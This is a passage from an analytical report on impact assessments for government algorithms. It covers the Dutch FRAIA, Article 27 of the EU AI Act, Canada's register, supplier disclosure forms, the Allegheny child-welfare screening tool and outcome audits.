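2. What: the data and the algorithm, including its accuracy.
3. How: what staff will do with the output and who will supervise its use.
4. Fundamental rights: which rights the system affects and how seriously, whether it will achieve its aim, whether something less intrusive would, and whether the benefit justifies the harm.

The first and last parts give officials a reason to reconsider whether they need the system. Crawford and Calo found that the values-in-design approach lacked such a reason.

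*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) reports on a completed FRAIA obtained from an unnamed Dutch city. The assessment concerned Avola, a tool that applies written welfare rules to an applicant's details and helps the caseworker decide whether the person is eligible. Avola follows coded rules instead of learning from past cases, but it can still give a wrong answer if the applicant's records are out of date.

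One question on the form was about how the city tracked Avola's errors. Officials answered that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Since nobody counted the errors, the city had no good way of knowing they were marginal. Officials also wrote that "legal tests" took place before launch, but did not describe them. The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights.

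Residents could see much less than this, because the city's public algorithm register stated only that officials had carried out a FRAIA and a data protection assessment. De Troya and colleagues studied the possible effects of this gap through workshops with city staff, ombudsman staff and civil society organisations, followed by a hazard analysis. In one of their scenarios, an old record causes Avola to give the wrong answer, and the caseworker accepts it. The applicant complains, and the city sends the complaint back to the same caseworker. Because nobody adds up the complaints, the developer never learns that the error is common. An ombudsman who then asks for the FRAIA finds too little in it to check how Avola applies the law.

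This scenario is hypothetical, and one form from one city is weak evidence about the others. Some of the thin answers probably came from a lack of expertise or money, and the city also lacked the capacity to involve residents as FRAIA's designers intended. They meant the assessment to help officials think, not to satisfy an auditor. De Troya and colleagues also cite Nieuwenhuizen (2025), who found that algorithm registers can have a "disciplinary effect", prompting organisations to take stock of their systems and the risks. Completing a FRAIA might do the same even if the written answers are poor, but outsiders could not tell.

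### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act concerns "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in welfare, employment, policing and the courts. The version adopted in 2024 required public bodies and private providers of public services to assess such a system's impact before first using it. The duty also applied to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It did not apply to systems for running critical infrastructure.

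The organisation had to describe how it would use the system, how often and for how long, which groups the system was likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer. It also had to explain how staff would oversee the system and what would happen if something went wrong, including how people could complain. It then had to notify a supervisory authority of the results. In similar cases, it could rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the supplier. Article 27 did not include a score or set a level of risk at which an organisation had to abandon its plans.

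The duty was originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with most other rules for these systems. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The Omnibus also eased the duty itself. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists "greater allowances" for Article 27 assessments among the law's significant reforms.

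Assessments could also improve because organisations that use high-risk systems, and not only the developers, are now allowed to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They don't have to do so.

The civil society group ECNL opposed the delay. Its *AI Omnibus* warns that suppliers will probably rush systems that break the new rules onto the market before the deadline. They have a reason to, because a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system by then can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The original Act did require public authorities and their suppliers to bring older systems into line, but only by August 2030.

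### How many assessments the public can see

Canada has the longest record of the three. In November 2025 it published a register of 409 AI systems at 42 federal organisations. Das, Tessono and colleagues (*Bureaucratic Silences*, 2026) read every entry and noted how few completed impact assessments there were. They also cite a separate count by a research centre at Western University in Ontario, which found published government assessments for only about 12 of 303 automated tools (4 per cent).

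This figure is not a compliance rate, because the federal register does not identify which systems need an assessment. About 86 per cent of the systems on the register are for government employees, and many of them translate, search or summarise documents. The directive probably doesn't cover most of these, because they play no part in decisions about clients.

Some entries suggest that the gap matters anyway. The border agency uses a tool called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods, drawing on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers check the flags. Chinook, a tool that immigration staff use in processing visa applications, does not appear under that name, although its use has caused wide concern. Das and colleagues analysed only descriptions of systems, so neither they nor anyone else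 who relies on the register can tell whether officers check the flags well.

### What suppliers leave out

Outside suppliers developed 38 per cent of the systems on Canada's register. A department that buys a system has to get many of its answers from the supplier, including what data the system was trained on and how well it performs. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of American suppliers, gives an idea of the answers a department might receive. It examined 39 completed FactSheets, voluntary forms with 23 open questions that a coalition of state and local governments designed for companies selling AI to them.

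Of the 39 companies, 16 got the top score on a three-point disclosure scale for explaining their product's purpose and limits. For training data, 22 got the lowest score. One company wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one of the forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those named or alluded to a way of measuring performance. Others gave figures such as 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing", without describing the test.

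The researchers also interviewed 19 people from suppliers and public agencies. Suppliers treated the forms partly as advertising, because the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable list, but they also worried about giving information to competitors. A compulsory form that stayed confidential might get fuller answers, though nobody has tested this. Kuehnert and colleagues defend the FactSheets as a way to start a conversation. For example, one company wrote that it dealt with bias through "a mandatory human review process". A buyer who reads that at least knows to ask who does the reviewing and how.

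Canada's rules give the lowest risk score to each question about risk that a department cannot answer. If a department buys an AI system and never follows up, the system's risk score would be lower the less the supplier discloses. Counting unknown answers as high risk would fix this and give suppliers a reason to disclose more.

### What Allegheny County wrote down

Officials can also leave information out of an assessment because it doesn't fit the assessment's categories. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, call this the "legibility trap". They examined 22 documents about three American cases and argue that agencies record the kinds of public comment that are easy to count or act on, such as attendance at meetings or worries about data security, but fail to record the objection that a system should not exist.

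Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, when someone calls the child-welfare hotline to report suspected maltreatment. The county did much of what an official assessment would require. It held a competition to choose the developers, commissioned an outside ethical review, and had outside evaluators study the tool's introduction and effects.

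The county said that community engagement was a priority throughout and that it held six meetings about the project. But the participants named in the evaluation were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document that listed a family that had been through the system as a participant. When people at the meetings asked whether the tool would collect new data on families, presenters answered that it used only data the county already had. Brown and colleagues (2019), in research with affected families, recorded a deeper objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. The official documents don't mention this objection, even as one the county considered and rejected.

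The documents cannot show whether anyone raised this objection at the county's meetings. All eight Allegheny documents are official, and the study by Brown and colleagues came out three years after the launch. The county may have ignored the objection or never asked the people who would have made it, and in either case officials did not have to answer it.

Stanford researchers evaluated the tool for the county in 2019 and found that it modestly improved the identification of children who needed further help. It also narrowed the gap between black and white children in how often the county opened a case, but it did not make call screeners more consistent. The outside ethical review argued that there were "significant ethical issues in not using" the most accurate measure of risk available.

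Other evidence suggests that staff deserve some of the credit. Pandey and Saxena cite an independent study (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between the rates at which calls about black and white children led to an investigation. Staff who used their own judgement alongside the score reduced the disparity to 9 per cent. An assessment of the model alone would have overstated the disparity, as would one that assumed staff would always follow the score.

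None of these results addresses the families' objection. A tool can be accurate and still make poor families easier to investigate, because they have used more public services and so have longer records. The county could reasonably reply that a neglected child needs help, whatever brought the family to its attention. The public should be able to read both arguments in an assessment.

The example of Oakland, California, strengthens such arguments. Before the city can acquire surveillance technology, its council must consider the advice of a privacy commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents it had requested. Pandey and Saxena treat Oakland as a partial escape from the legibility trap, and its difficulties as the same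 trap in another place. This makes their theory hard to disprove, since both success and failure seem to confirm it. Still, Oakland's council had to consider the advice before it could act, which was not required in Allegheny.

Canada's questionnaire has four questions about consultation, including whether it revealed concerns and how the department will address them. These questions carry 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A project needs only 62 points for the full reduction in its risk score, so a department could consult nobody and still get the reduction from the other 67 points.

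### Officials who assess their own projects

In all three schemes, the organisation that wants the system assesses it. In Canada, the responsible official is the one who runs the programme. That official knows the work better than an outsider would, but may have promised savings that depend on the system. Canada addresses this with expert review and publication, both of which are still required at Level II after the reduction in the risk score. An expert who reads a published form can at least notice an implausible answer, which would be impossible if the expert saw only the word "yes" beside "FRAIA".

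Making assessments compulsory does not guarantee that organisations will publish them. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5 per cent of the employers covered by the law published one, according to *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026). In Canada, the department that wrote the rules was the only one that had submitted an assessment at the time of Research Money's early report.

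Another common complaint is that the forms come after the decision to build. Canada's assessment starts at the design stage, and Article 27 requires one only before first use, when an organisation may already have signed a contract. Canadian departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, but lawyers will mainly consider whether a project is legal. FRAIA's first part could be useful at conception if officials completed it then. In the Dutch city, the aldermen who commission a system such as Avola also receive the results of its assessment and can refuse to approve it, though they would be rejecting something they asked for.

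An assessment during design can still be useful. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, assessed 13 AI projects in Africa and Asia, most of them at an early stage. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee harvests from photographs, it recommended a better balance of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' names before any data became public. Both changes are much easier to make early in a project. The developers could decide whether to make them, since they got no certificate or contract in return.

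Examples of a review stopping a system are rarer. In the clearest ones, someone with the power to stop the system examined it in use, and no official form was involved. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check because of a live pilot. In Buenos Aires, a court ordered technical examinations of a facial recognition system that police could lawfully use only to look for fugitives. The examinations found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the system was declared unconstitutional.

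The most serious weakness is that hardly anyone checks an assessment against what happened later. None of these studies compares the effects officials predicted on a form with the system's actual effects. The same evidence is missing for workshops and other brainstorming methods. Canada's duty to monitor outcomes could help provide this evidence if departments published the results beside the original answers.

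### Is the institution ready?

*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, May 2026) proposes a five-part framework for checking the organisation that will receive a system. The table applies each part to the invented benefits office.

| Part | What it covers | A reason for the office to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Institution and operations | Approvals, training, fit with daily work | Nobody has trained the staff who will review flagged claims |
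| Data | Whether the data represent the people concerned and staff can obtain them | Records from rural offices are missing |
| Human oversight | Qualified reviewers with the authority to overrule the system | Two reviewers would have to handle 400 claims a day |
| Money | Funding after the pilot | The budget has no money for retraining the model |
| Law | Consent, data sharing and a way to appeal | Another ministry has not agreed to share its data |

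The team then decides whether the organisation is ready for internal tests, a limited pilot, wider use or none of these. The team does not calculate a total score, because a large budget cannot make up for an illegal use of data. Some gaps should stop a project, while others should only limit its size. Legara and colleagues want the team to include frontline staff and an outside reviewer, and to repeat the assessment before each expansion.

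The framework comes from two projects in a large public school system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. Developers collected data at one school and built an early model within two months. Getting approval and access at more schools took over six months longer, and the project's leaders held back a faster rollout because the data came from too few kinds of places. The other project looks for signs of learning difficulties in recordings of children reading aloud. Before wider use, internal reviewers required limits on who could see the scores, safeguards against stigmatising labels, and somewhere to refer the children.

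These are good examples of a review slowing a project for sensible reasons. They don't show that the framework works, because the school system made these decisions before the framework existed, and the framework was built around them. The framework would have revealed the lack of guidance for Chicago's district commanders. It would be less useful against a harmful policy, since a well-funded and well-staffed organisation can be entirely ready to carry one out.

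### Checking outcomes

In July 2026 Galdon Clavell and Magaard argued that evaluators should focus more on what happens to the people a system scores, flags or advises than on the model. They point out that outside groups can often study outcomes without access to the code. They also expect suppliers to design more carefully if they know someone will measure the effects.

In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a risk model for child welfare in a Latin American country. The model scored 3.9 million children each month, and its developers reported an area under the curve of 0.94, which is excellent. But the event it predicted, entry into a programme that separates a child from the family, happened to only about 3 children in 1,000. At the alert threshold, the model found 73 per cent of these children.

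Out of 100,000 children, about 300 would enter the programme. If the highest-scoring 5 per cent triggered alerts, staff would receive 5,000 names, including about 219 of the 300 but not the other 81. About 96 per cent of the alerts would concern children who were not going to be separated. Some of those children might need help anyway, but the model could not identify them. It predicted only separation, which its developers had chosen because it was the easiest outcome to predict. Many children suffer serious harm without entering the programme. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data had not included any.

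The audit found serious faults, but mostly by examining the model and its data. It did not establish whether children were safer after an alert than similar children without one, so it supports the case for independent scrutiny better than the case for assessing effects beyond the model. Eticas also sells audits and would benefit if funders required them, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend. Their argument for publishing audits is harder to dismiss. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it, so the public could not find out whether anyone had fixed the faults.

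Outcomes also cannot be measured until people have lived with the system, and a comparison as good as Dane County's takes planning and years of follow-up. An early assessment is still necessary, both to decide whether the system is safe enough to try and to collect the data for a comparison.

In a 2019 guide for the public sector, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed assessing a system's effects on people three times: while defining the problem, before implementation, and after launch. Canada's schedule is similar but begins with design. Repeating the form adds little if officials only update their descriptions, so the benefits office should put numbers in the first version. The office could predict that 30 per cent of flagged claims will contain an error, that staff will overrule the model in one case out of ten, and that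 no group will wait more than a week longer for payment. A year after launch, someone from outside the office could add the actual figures beside the predictions and publish both.
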